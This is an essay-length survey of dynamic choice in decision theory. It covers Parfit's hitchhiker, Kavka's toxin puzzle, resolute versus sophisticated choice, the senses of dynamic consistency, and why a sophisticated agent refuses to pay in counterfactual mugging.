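Once home, the traveller would choose between paying $1,000 and paying nothing, and she would keep the money. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this and rules out the plan to pay. The driver predicts it too, so the traveller spends the night in the desert.

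Now suppose she can give him a watch worth $3,000 to her, which he will return when she pays. At home, she would rather pay $1,000 than lose the watch. He predicts that she will pay, so he takes her home, and she ends up only $1,000 worse off. She would have paid any fee below $9,000 for an arrangement like this.

Parfit considers the objection that she could simply decide to keep her promise, since that decision would get her home. He replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." She can decide to pay only if she believes that she sometimes acts against her own interests. She might be better off becoming such a person, and Parfit argues that, under the self-interest theory of rationality, she should do so if she can. But paying would still be irrational under that theory. A sophisticated agent can agree that the change is worth making. If a pill would make her care enough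 about keeping promises to pay the driver, she should buy it for the same reason that the television watcher buys the timer.

The two versions differ for a naive traveller. She could promise sincerely and might deceive a driver who judged her by her face, but a driver who could predict whether she would pay would leave her behind. The counterfactual mugger resembles the second driver because he predicts what the agent will do.

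The sophisticated verdict is harder to accept here than in the television example. Once the watcher has seen the first episode, she wants something different from what she wanted before the break. But the traveller prefers being rescued and paying to not being rescued, both in the desert and at home. Kavka's agent has equally stable preferences, since he would always rather have the million and be ill for a day than be healthy without it.

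### Can a resolution create a reason?

Gauthier and McClennen argue that, in cases like these, a rational agent would carry out her resolution and can therefore make it. Gauthier builds his argument on Hume's example of two farmers. He supposes that the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and so need not worry about his reputation. The farmer's neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return. He can't sincerely assure her of this if he expects to have good reason not to help her when the time comes.

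Gauthier then considers how someone might defend the usual view that it is always rational to do what will have the best consequences from now on. The defender might say that the assurance gives the farmer a reason to help his neighbour, but one outweighed by the effort he would save by not helping. But the farmer would know this when giving the assurance, so he could not give it sincerely. Saying that the reason is stronger at first and weaker at harvest time does not help, because he can foresee that too. Finally, the defender might suggest that the farmer convince himself of a false theory on which returning the help is rational. Gauthier accepts that this could work, but objects that a theory of rationality should not require people to give it up to achieve the aims it tells them to pursue.

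Gauthier proposes to judge ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes overall when she uses them, including the opportunities they open up. An action is then rational if the best way of deliberating would select it. A person can get the million if she will drink the toxin because she resolved to, but not if she deliberates only about future consequences. Gauthier therefore concludes that she should drink it. He adds that if it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch to get the million, just making up her mind must be better still.

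Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's related idea that the agent can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". According to Verbeek, McClennen claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate, and suggests it may help that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

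A defender of sophisticated choice can grant that the ability to make such resolutions would be valuable, but she will ask what reason the later self has for keeping one. If, when Kavka's agent faces the toxin, having resolved to drink it matters more to her than avoiding a day's illness, then she has a new reason to drink, and the table above left out one of her payoffs. If it does not, Gauthier is asking her to do what she then thinks worse. The million was a reason to have the intention, but she already has the million or has missed it, and drinking will not change that. The traveller is in the same position once the driver has taken her home.

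Gauthier would say that this reply assumes that only future consequences can give her a reason to act, which he denies. In his view, her reason to drink comes from her reason to form the intention. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises Gauthier and McClennen on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it.

The success of resolute agents doesn't show that being resolute is rational either. Verbeek reports an argument by the philosopher David Velleman that choosing a theory of rational choice for its benefits is itself a choice, and so relies on some view of how to choose rationally. In the toxin case, the agent gains from being resolute whether or not drinking is a good idea. That gives her a motive to believe that drinking is rational, but not evidence that it is. Verbeek hesitates to call Gauthier's approach circular, since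 a pragmatist may hold that a theory of choice needs no justification beyond its success. But he too concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational.

### Which resolutions Gauthier would keep

Gauthier does not think people should keep every resolution. In earlier work, he held that if it was rational to commit oneself, it was rational to follow through. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a case that makes this hard to believe. One of two people on a desert island keeps trying to make the other his slave by threatening to set off a bomb. The other reasonably makes himself into someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the principle Gauthier once accepted, it would be rational to ignore this threat and die.

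By 1994, Gauthier held that it is rational to keep a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had made no commitment. If she offers $100 for something worth at least that much to her, she should pay, even if she later realises that the seller would have taken $50. But if she threatens someone and the threat fails, she should not normally carry it out, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

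This test also releases an agent from commitments to some gambles that were worth taking. In Gauthier's example, a farmer who works alone gets 5. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting nothing, so cooperation is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him in advance. He learns whether he is lucky before his turn to help. If he is unlucky, keeping his word would leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had with no commitment, so by this test he should break it. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if they help each other, and nothing if she helps him and he doesn't help her. There is only a 0.8 chance that he will return her help, so helping him is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, and she refuses.

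Someone who resolved before the coin toss to pay the counterfactual mugger would be in the unlucky farmer's position after tails. Paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had made no resolution, so by Gauthier's test the resolution would no longer bind her, even though the plan to pay had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Gauthier allows that keeping a commitment at a loss can be rational if it belongs to a general policy that leaves the agent better off overall. She could appeal to this if she expected to gain from such a policy in other cases, but not if the mugging were a single event with nothing else at stake.

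### What would count as a new reason

A sophisticated agent can take account of a resolution if it changes what she will care about or what will happen to her. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from promises they make to themselves. If the television watcher were one of them, and would lose more than 2 in self-respect by breaking her resolution, she would stop after one episode. To drink the toxin, she would need to care more about keeping her word, valuing it above the $10,000 she would pay to avoid a day's illness. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* likewise treats valuing steadfastness for its own sake as a possible reason to drink that the puzzle has to exclude.

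The psychiatrist George Ainslie suggested another source of reasons, which he called private side bets. A person stakes her confidence in her future self-control on what she does now. Suppose the television watcher expects twenty more coffee breaks and believes that if she gives in today, she will never again trust herself to stop after one episode. She would then leave the television off at each later break and get 5 instead of 10. By watching a second episode today, she would gain 2 but lose 20 × 5 = 100 over the later breaks, if she counts them at full value. This gives her a strong reason to stop after one episode, and backward induction can take it into account.

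*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests that reflective agents could use private side bets to deal with situations like the toxin puzzle. This would work for Kavka's agent if she believed that not drinking the toxin would undermine her other resolutions. But she may find it easy to treat a billionaire with a brain scanner as a special case, and if she can break this resolution and still trust the rest, she has nothing at stake in the bet.

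Michael Bratman links the rationality of keeping a plan to later regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a rational planner should take seriously how she will see things when the plan is over. The television watcher would regret a second episode, because her original ranking would return. Bratman has more recently suggested that a planner in her position may be under rational pressure to change her present preferences. A sophisticated agent who expected to respond to that pressure could count on stopping. Kavka's agent would not regret leaving the toxin alone, since she would have a million dollars and her health. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin. According to the encyclopedia, there is no widespread agreement that drinking it is rational, although most philosophers accept that people should resist temptation in more ordinary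 cases.

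## What it means to be dynamically consistent

A sophisticated agent who faces Kavka's toxin puzzle predicts tonight that she will not drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, so she plans not to drink it. She follows her plan, but she does not get the million dollars offered for intending to drink it. Writers would disagree about whether to call her dynamically consistent, because they use the phrase for different properties.

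### Several properties with one name

An agent has plan consistency if she does at each point what she planned to do there. Lotito uses "dynamic consistency" in this sense, holding that a rational agent carries out the plan she adopted unless she gets new information or makes an involuntary error. A sophisticated agent has plan consistency whenever she predicts her own choices correctly, because she never adopts a plan she expects to drop.

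An agent has preference consistency if the plan she ranked best at the start is still the one she ranks best at every later point. The television watcher lacks it, because her ranking changes after the first episode. She can still have plan consistency, by planning to leave the set off and then leaving it off. Someone can also have preference consistency without plan consistency, if she keeps ranking the same plan first but weakness of will stops her from following it.

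Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, applies a stricter test. An observer cannot see an agent's plan, so Etchart-Vincent compares two versions of the same problem, one in which the agent makes her choices as they come up and one in which she settles them all at the outset, before any chance event. She is dynamically consistent if she chooses the same way in both. Hammond's potential addict fails this test even if she is sophisticated. If she could settle everything at once, she would take the drug for a while and stop, but when she has to choose in stages she never starts. Etchart-Vincent calls the consistency she does have "behavioural consistency". Lotito calls the sophisticated agent dynamically consistent and Etchart-Vincent says she may not be, but they agree about what she does.

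Some writers call an agent "dynamically stable" if the power to bind herself would never change what she ends up doing. Neither the sophisticated nor the naive television watcher is stable in this sense, because the timer would change how much each of them watches. Apart from ties, this test is nearly equivalent to Etchart-Vincent's, since both compare what the agent does in stages with what she would have settled on at the start.

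At the other extreme, Lotito describes a notion from Hammond's work of the early 1980s that every agent satisfies, because any series of choices carries out some plan. The naive watcher who watches two episodes carries out the plan to watch two, although she never adopted it. On this reading, we can't judge how well someone chooses from the fact that she is consistent.

### What each kind of chooser gives up

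The disagreement between naive, sophisticated and resolute choice also involves separability, the principle that what to choose at a point depends only on what can still happen from there. In McClennen's version, an agent partway through a decision tree should choose as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history. When an agent's preferences conflict over time, the three approaches compare as follows.

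| | Plan consistency | Separability | Reaches the plan she valued most at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolute | Yes | No | Yes |

An agent cannot have all three properties when the plan she valued most requires her to choose x at some later point, but she would choose y if she met the rest of the tree as a new problem. If she respects separability, she chooses y and departs from the plan. The sophisticated agent therefore has as many of these properties as anyone who respects separability can have. She achieves plan consistency by adopting a plan that fits the choice she will make later, whereas the resolute agent sticks to her original plan even where she would otherwise choose differently.

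### Why the conflict usually doesn't arise

For an agent who maximises expected utility, has stable tastes and updates by conditionalisation, the three properties normally come together. The proof is short. Suppose chance will send her down one of n branches, where branch i has probability pᵢ, and she will have a choice to make on each. A plan a = (a₁, …, aₙ) names an option for every branch. Let uᵢ(aᵢ) be the expected utility of option aᵢ on branch i, calculated with the probabilities she will have when she gets there. The ex ante value of the plan is

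V(a) = p₁u₁(a₁) + p₂u₂(a₂) + … + pₙuₙ(aₙ)

Now suppose that plan a* has the highest ex ante value, but that on some branch k, which she has a positive chance of reaching, an option b would be better than a*ₖ. Replace a*ₖ with b and leave the rest of the plan alone. Only one term in the sum changes, and V rises by

pₖ × [uₖ(b) − uₖ(a*ₖ)] > 0

Then a* did not have the highest value, which contradicts the supposition. So the best plan is best on every branch she might reach.

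At branch k, the option she planned is still the best one, so she has preference consistency and, since she acts on her preferences, plan consistency. She can work out what is best there from uₖ alone, which describes only what can still happen, so she respects separability. The plan she carries out has the highest ex ante value. If two options tie on a branch, she may switch from one to the other, but she loses no value by switching, either ex ante or on the branch. Binding herself to a plan cannot help her, because it could at best hold her to one as good as the plan she will carry out anyway.

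In the concert example, going when the forecast is foul instead of staying at home makes that branch worse by 4, which lowers the plan's value by 0.5 × 4 = 2. For a longer tree, she can apply the same argument within each branch. If she also has a choice before the chance event, she can find the best continuation after each option and then compare the options.

The proof depends on being able to change one term without touching the others, which requires this assumption:

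*What the agent gets on a branch depends only on what she does on that branch.*

The probabilities of the branches must not depend on her plan either. In most problems this condition needs no mention, because each outcome is at the end of a single path through the tree, and no choice on a different path can change it. Huntley and Troffaes explicitly state a closely related assumption, which they call act-state independence, and do not study cases that violate it. The counterfactual mugger breaks the assumption by paying on one branch for what the agent would do on the other.

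The proof also requires that she conditionalise, keep the same tastes, and value plans by their expected utility. If she conditionalises, the probability of reaching branch i and then getting a certain outcome equals pᵢ times the probability she will assign to that outcome once there. If she updated in some other way, the expected utilities she acted on later would not be the ones that went into V.

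### How preferences come apart from plans

When an agent's tastes change, as the television watcher's do, the plan with the highest V is still best on each branch by her original utilities, but she chooses by her new ones when she gets there.

An agent who doesn't maximise expected utility can also lose the agreement without any change in her tastes. Suppose she prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. Economists call a reversal like this the common-ratio effect. Lotito gives a similar case, with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

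No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let getting nothing have utility 0. The first preference then requires

u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000)

and the second requires

0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the first.

The choice can be set out as a tree. With probability 0.75 the agent gets nothing. With probability 0.25 she reaches a choice point, where she can take $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. At the start, the plan to take the sure money amounts to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The plan to gamble amounts to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8), and she prefers that. But if she reaches the choice point, she prefers the certain $3,000, even though her plan had already allowed for everything she has learned.

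McClennen adds an option to a tree of this kind, which illustrates the difference between naive and sophisticated choice. Before the draw, the agent can leave the tree and accept a side bet that pays $3,001 if the draw would have taken her to the choice point and $1 if not. Suppose the extra dollar isn't enough to make her prefer the side bet to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. At the start, she ranks the chance of $4,000 first, the side bet second, and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 last.

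| | Before the draw | At the choice point | What her choices amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays in, planning to gamble | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the side bet | Does not reach it | 25% chance of $3,001, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Stays in, planning to gamble | Gambles | 20% chance of $4,000 |

The naive agent ends up with the prospect she ranked last. She would have had a dollar more from the side bet whichever way the draw went. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would take the $3,000, so she avoids that loss. Lotito reports that the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who developed a model of sophisticated choice for such agents, consider it self-deceiving to adopt a plan one knows one will abandon.

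Sophisticated choice has a drawback here too. The agent would choose a ticket with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over the side bet, yet she rejects the plan that would give her the same chance, because it has to be carried out in two stages. In McClennen's terms, she treats a single choice among plans differently from the same plans spread over several choices. She would even pay a small fee to fix her decision before the draw instead of waiting to see whether she reaches the choice point, although waiting is free and would tell her more. Etchart-Vincent lists aversion to free information among the undesirable consequences that can follow from violating expected utility. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends paying to avoid free evidence by distinguishing what is rational for an agent's beliefs from what is rational for her aims.

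### Hammond's argument

Hammond would blame the preferences. His consequentialism is the principle that an agent should value acts only by their consequences, and in 1988 he argued that anyone who follows it consistently through every decision tree must satisfy the main axioms of expected utility. The common-ratio preferences violate one of these axioms, independence, which requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases.

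Huntley and Troffaes explain that Hammond requires two things of an agent. If two trees offer the same gambles, her choices should lead her to the same gambles in both. She should also choose in the remaining part of a tree as she would if that part stood alone, a condition called separability. To see how independence follows, let A be $3,000 for certain and B an 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

1. If she settles everything before the draw, she chooses between a 25 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of B.
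2. A tree in which she chooses after the draw offers the same gambles. By the first requirement, she takes A at the choice point exactly when she would have picked the 25 per cent chance of A before the draw.
3. By separability, she takes A at the choice point exactly when she prefers A to B in a direct choice.

She therefore prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a 25 per cent chance of A to a 25 per cent chance of B. The same argument works for any prospects and any chance above zero, so it yields independence.

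The argument treats a 25 per cent chance of an 80 per cent chance as a 20 per cent chance, a step called reduction. To keep the common-ratio preferences, someone has to reject reduction or one of Hammond's two requirements. The naive and sophisticated agents drop the first requirement, and the resolute agent drops separability. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction but that theorists have rarely chosen to reject it, perhaps because doing so makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to calculate.

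Hammond's argument also requires that the agent follow the same principles in every possible tree, so she could not answer it by saying that she is unlikely to face the side bet. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) still uses an unrestricted range of finite decision trees, including the subtrees that remain after some choices and chance events.

### What the undrawn balls could matter for

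The best case for separability is an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, which Lotito recounts. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock the agent will draw one at random. An orange ball wins a prize, Q. A white ball gives her a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55 someone asks her to announce what she will choose if she draws a white ball, and at 9.05, if she has drawn one, she makes the choice. Raiffa asks whether her choice at 9.05 would depend on Q, and whether it would differ from her announcement.

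The natural answer to both questions is no, but many people's preferences in the Allais paradox require a yes to at least one. If Q is $1 million, announcing the sure money guarantees them a million, and most people prefer that to a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of leaving them with nothing. If Q is nothing, they face the original two-stage Allais problem, and most prefer the plan to gamble. Someone who kept to both announcements would, after drawing a white ball, take the sure million if an orange ball would have paid $1 million and gamble if it would have paid nothing. But by 9.05 she can no longer win the orange prize, and everything that can still happen to her is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how the value of Q could give her a reason to choose differently.

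Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers that the value of Q can matter to her after the draw for the same reason it mattered before. As Lotito explains his view, a risk the agent has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", and this does not make it irrelevant. A diner who has finished a heavy starter may want a lighter main course than she would have ordered on an empty stomach. In the common-ratio tree, Machina's agent does not compare $3,000 with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 when she reaches the choice point. She keeps the 75 per cent chance of nothing in her calculation, as a risk she has already run, and goes on comparing

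- nothing with probability 0.75, and $3,000 with probability 0.25
- nothing with probability 0.80, and $4,000 with probability 0.20.

She prefers the second, as she did at the start, so she gambles.

Lotito treats this approach as substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice, and it leads to the same actions. But McClennen's agent may have to choose against her preferences, whereas Machina's agent has preference consistency and gambles because she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences makes little sense. This objection applies to McClennen's agent but not to Machina's, whose later preferences take the earlier risk into account.

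Machina's answer rests on an objection to Hammond's argument. For an agent with the Allais preferences, the value of what happens on one branch depends on what might have happened on the others. Separability requires her to ignore those other branches once the draw is over. If her preferences were reasonable before the draw, she can fairly ask why they should stop applying afterwards. A defender of expected utility who simply assumes that they do assumes the point in dispute.

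The diner really ate the starter, whereas the agent with the white ball only might have won the orange prize, so the comparison is not exact. A well-known example from this debate is closer. A parent has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either of them. She tosses, and her daughter wins. If she treated the rest of the problem as new, she would again prefer tossing to giving, so she would keep tossing. Most people think that she should give the treat to her daughter, and this is fair because her son could have won the toss.

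A defender of separability can reply that this example describes the outcomes incompletely. The parent prefers "my daughter has the treat after winning a fair toss" to "my daughter has the treat because I picked her". If the outcome includes the toss, giving her the treat is the best thing the parent can still do, and separability permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same reply for the Allais paradox, where John Broome suggests describing the outcomes more fully. A person who wins nothing after turning down certain money might feel a regret that they would not feel after losing a long shot.

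If the agent in the common-ratio tree feels this regret, her conflict may disappear. Gambling at the choice point means turning down a certain $3,000, whatever she planned beforehand, so the plan to gamble is worse for her than a plain ticket with a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. She may then prefer, from the start, the plan to take the $3,000. But according to the encyclopedia, someone could use redescription to excuse any violation of expected utility. Redescription is more convincing for the parent, who can say what the toss adds, than for an agent who feels no regret and evaluates the gamble as a whole.

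Machina's approach also raises the question of how far back the agent should look. If risks she has already run can affect what she should do, she needs a reason to count the draw but not every other lottery she has lost. She could start from the point at which she adopted her plan, but then two people with identical prospects and tastes might have to choose differently because one began planning a day earlier. An agent who respects separability can ignore past risks. She can also solve the end of a tree without knowing the rest of it, which makes backward induction possible.

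### McClennen's practical argument

McClennen argues from how well agents do by their own standards. Defenders of expected utility often say that people who violate it do badly by that measure, and the naive agent who passes up the side bet does. McClennen breaks Hammond's principle into separate conditions, one of which is separability, and shows that the expected-utility axioms follow only when all of them hold. The resolute agent rejects separability, keeps her common-ratio preferences and avoids the naive agent's loss. She also gets the prospect she ranked first, while the sophisticated agent, who accepts separability, gets only her second choice. If the case for a principle of rational choice is that it serves the agent's aims, separability seems to fail in just those cases where it makes a difference.

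This argument measures success by the agent's ranking at the start. At the choice point, the resolute agent gives up $3,000 for the gamble, even though she ranks the $3,000 higher when she considers the two options on their own. If the gamble fails, she goes home with nothing when she could have had $3,000, and the gamble did not protect her against anything still to come. McClennen can answer that the earlier ranking covered the whole problem, while the later one covers only what is left of it. His opponent can reply that what is left is all the agent can still affect. Results cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which ranking to measure them by.

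The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of resolute choice and defenders of sophisticated choice may also be talking about different problems. Defenders of resolute choice may be thinking of cases where the agent is not really free, at later "choice points", to choose by her preferences at the time. If so, adopting a plan in effect binds her, and a sophisticated agent would adopt the same plan. The encyclopedia keeps to the standard reading, on which she is free at every choice point, and takes rational agents to be sophisticated.

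## Why a sophisticated agent refuses the mugger

Kavka's agent and Parfit's traveller both lose out because someone can tell what they will do later. The counterfactual mugger also acts on what the agent will do, but it tosses a coin first, and she knows she has lost the toss when she chooses whether to pay. A sophisticated agent refuses. Her short argument rests on premises that some people who would pay do not accept.

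### The terms of the game

The predictor in *Counterfactual Mugging* asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over the $100 after tails, which it can work out without asking her. She learns all of this after the coin has landed tails.

Nesov rules out several reasons she might have for paying. Her decision affects nothing else. She will never meet the predictor again, so she cannot hope that paying now will bring her $10,000 next time. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, to address readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a truly random coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others. They might pay for the sake of their counterparts who saw heads, but with Nesov's coin there are hardly any such counterparts.

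Paying can look more sensible without these conditions. One reader of the article imagined a lottery with a $10,000 prize and two tickets left. While you are out, a friend spends $100 on one of them for you. It loses, and he asks you to pay him back. A second reader thought you would still owe him the money. Another replied that you also have a long friendship to protect, which nobody has with the predictor.

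### What the two plans are worth

With a perfect predictor, the plan to pay if asked has an ex ante value of $4,950, and the plan to refuse has an ex ante value of $0. In Nesov's version the agent never considers the game before the toss, so these are the values she would have calculated if someone had described the game to her beforehand.

The predictor does not need to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability a, whichever way she would choose. Then

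pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × a × $10,000 = $5,000a − $50

refuse if asked: 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000a

Refusing is now worth something, because a fallible predictor will sometimes reward an agent who would not have paid. Paying is the better plan when $5,000a − $50 is more than $5,000 − $5,000a, or when a is above 0.505. If the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time, paying is worth $2,500 and refusing $2,450. The threshold is close to chance because the payment is small compared with the reward.

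### Solving the tree

Suppose the agent hears about the game the day before. She can think about it as much as she likes, but she cannot bind herself to a choice. If the predictor is perfect, backward induction goes as follows.

1. Her only choice comes after tails. By then she will know how the coin landed, so her probability for heads will be zero. Paying will cost her $100 and gain her nothing. She predicts that she will refuse.
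2. The predictor can foresee this too, so after heads it will give her nothing.
3. With these results filled in, the game is a gamble that leaves her with $0 whichever way the coin lands.
4. The plan to pay if asked requires an act that she would not perform when the time came. It is not feasible, so she plans to refuse.

The concert and television examples have no equivalent of step 2, because the agent could write down the outcome of every branch before she began. With the mugger, she has to work out what she would choose after tails before she can say what happens after heads.

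Neither the prize nor the predictor's accuracy matters in step 1. If the predictor offered a billion dollars after heads and asked for one dollar after tails, she would still keep the dollar. A fallible predictor might reward her by mistake after heads, but that does not affect this step. In Nesov's version, she hears of the game only after tails, so step 1 is all of her reasoning.

### A plan kept and a ranking overturned

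This agent never departs from her plan to refuse. Sylvester Kollin made this point in 2024, in reply to a claim that causal and evidential agents are "dynamically unstable" here because they would commit to paying before the toss but do not pay after it. An agent who uses sophisticated choice, he noted, would not pay and is still dynamically consistent. Both sides were right in their own terms. She has plan consistency, but she is not stable, because she would act differently if she could bind herself.

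She also lacks preference consistency. Before the toss she ranks "pay if asked" above "refuse if asked", by $4,950 to $0. After tails she ranks it below, by −$100 to $0. For an agent like her, the branch-by-branch proof in the previous section seemed to exclude such a reversal. It assumed that what she gets on a branch depends only on what she does on that branch, and the predictor breaks this assumption. Let x be what she would do after tails. The ex ante value of her plan is

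V(x) = 0.5 × (what x brings her after tails) + 0.5 × (what x brings her after heads)

Here x appears in both terms, whereas in an ordinary tree the second term would depend on some other choice. Changing x from refusing to paying lowers the first term by $50 and raises the second by $5,000. Once the agent knows the coin has landed tails, she no longer counts the second term, which contained the only advantage of paying.

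*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, chs. 7 and 8)* formulates a principle that one might expect a sophisticated agent to satisfy, namely that a plan is "rationally choosable" if and only if it is "rationally implementable". Roughly, a plan is choosable if she could rationally settle on it in advance, certain that she would follow it, and implementable if she could rationally carry it out step by step. Before the toss and the prediction, paying if asked is choosable but not implementable. Refusing is implementable, but she would not choose it if she could settle the matter in advance.

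The same conflict can arise without a mysterious benefactor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules give Bob an incentive to state his true belief. He can't see Alice's face, but he reasons well about what she would do.

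If Alice never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low. But when it is high, Bob infers this from her silence, says 1, and she loses a dollar. Her expected loss is then 50 cents, so before the draw she would prefer to keep every card hidden.

Suppose she has drawn a low card. Showing it reduces her loss to zero, and hiding it could only cost her money, so a sophisticated Alice shows it. Bob knows she would, so if she hides her card, he can tell it is high. Her choice with a low card therefore determines her loss with a high one, just as the mugged agent's response to tails determines her payoff after heads. This requires Bob to understand Alice, but not to have special powers or reward anyone.

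### Why causal and evidential agents agree

The derivation did not specify the agent's static rule because the two main candidates give the same answer, though they disagree about Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem involving a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and she can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

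An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A causal agent takes both boxes, because she cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and taking the other one gives her an extra $1,000 either way.

Paying the mugger is also strong evidence of a favourable prediction. An agent who pays after tails has good reason to think that the predictor would have rewarded her after heads. But she already knows that the coin did not land heads. For the evidential agent,

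expected value of paying, given tails and that she pays = −$100

expected value of refusing, given tails and that she refuses = $0

The causal agent calculates the same two figures. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction affects how much money she will find in the box, so evidence about it is still relevant to her. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, the prediction doesn't affect anything she will receive.

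*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that is closer to the mugging, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. An evidential agent avoids looking, because she would take both boxes once she knew what was inside. Someone whom the mugger approaches after tails is like an agent who has already looked, because she knows how the coin landed.

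### What the refusal assumes

Step 1 of the derivation relies on three premises:

- Separability. What she should do after tails depends only on what can still happen.
- Updated beliefs. She chooses with the probabilities she has once she knows that the coin landed tails.
- Evaluation of acts. Her static rule compares the acts now open to her, rather than whole plans covering both ways the coin might have landed.

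The second and third premises work together. If she gives up only one of them, she still refuses.

| | Beliefs after tails | Beliefs before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| The rule compares acts | Refuse | Refuse |
| The rule compares whole plans | Refuse | Pay |

If she compares whole plans but uses her updated beliefs, she gives no weight to what the plans bring after heads, so paying is still $100 worse. Everitt and colleagues define an evidential rule that comes close to this. It treats all the agent's future actions as evidence, not only her next one, but also takes account of what she has observed. They ask whether such an agent could make rain less likely by adopting a policy of doing something very improbable if it rained. She could not, because the rule considers only policies that she would carry out, and once it was raining she would usually have something better to do. For the same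 reason, she could not raise her chances of a reward after heads by adopting a policy of paying after tails.

Now suppose she compares acts but uses her beliefs from before the toss. She hands over $100 only after tails. If she evaluates paying causally, it costs her $100 when the coin lands tails and makes no difference when it lands heads. Since each is equally likely, paying is worth $50 less than refusing. If she evaluates paying evidentially, she has to suppose that she pays, which implies that the coin landed tails.

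A rule that ranks whole plans by prior beliefs recommends paying, even after tails, because the plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950 and the plan to refuse has an expected value of $0. An agent with this rule can still use backward induction. She predicts that she will pay after tails, and the predictor foresees this, so she will get $10,000 after heads. "Pay if asked" is therefore a feasible plan, and it is the best one. She predicts her own choice correctly and does what she planned. Backward induction alone does not settle whether to pay. To conclude that the agent refuses, we also need a premise about how she will evaluate her options at the last choice point.

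This agent violates separability, because a prize she can no longer win affects what she does. Many writers would therefore not call her sophisticated. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, Rabinowicz (2020) treats separability as an assumption of sophisticated choice, and favours a policy without this assumption, which he calls wise choice. A wise chooser allows that what is rational late in a problem might depend on what she did, or could have done, earlier. Rabinowicz is concerned mainly with agents who violate expected utility. Giving up separability permits an agent to take account of the heads branch, but does not by itself require her to pay the mugger.

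There is a good case for accepting the premises together. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at different times as different decision-makers. They may share values, but they have different evidence, and each should do what is best given her own evidence. Their choices can together produce a bad result even if neither chose badly. The earlier self may bind the later one if she can, but merely intending that the later self will pay does not bind her, just as one person's endorsement of a social norm does not oblige everyone else to follow it.

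DiGiovanni illustrates this with a case like Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the traveller does, meets the traveller and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She is glad of the rescue, but burning money now would not help cause it. On this view, the traveller's later self is in the same position as the mother.

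The mugged agent has even less reason to pay than the traveller, who has at least been rescued. *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction. In some problems, an agent who reasons from her earlier standpoint does better in the situation she is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves, and by the time she decides, she no longer believes they exist.

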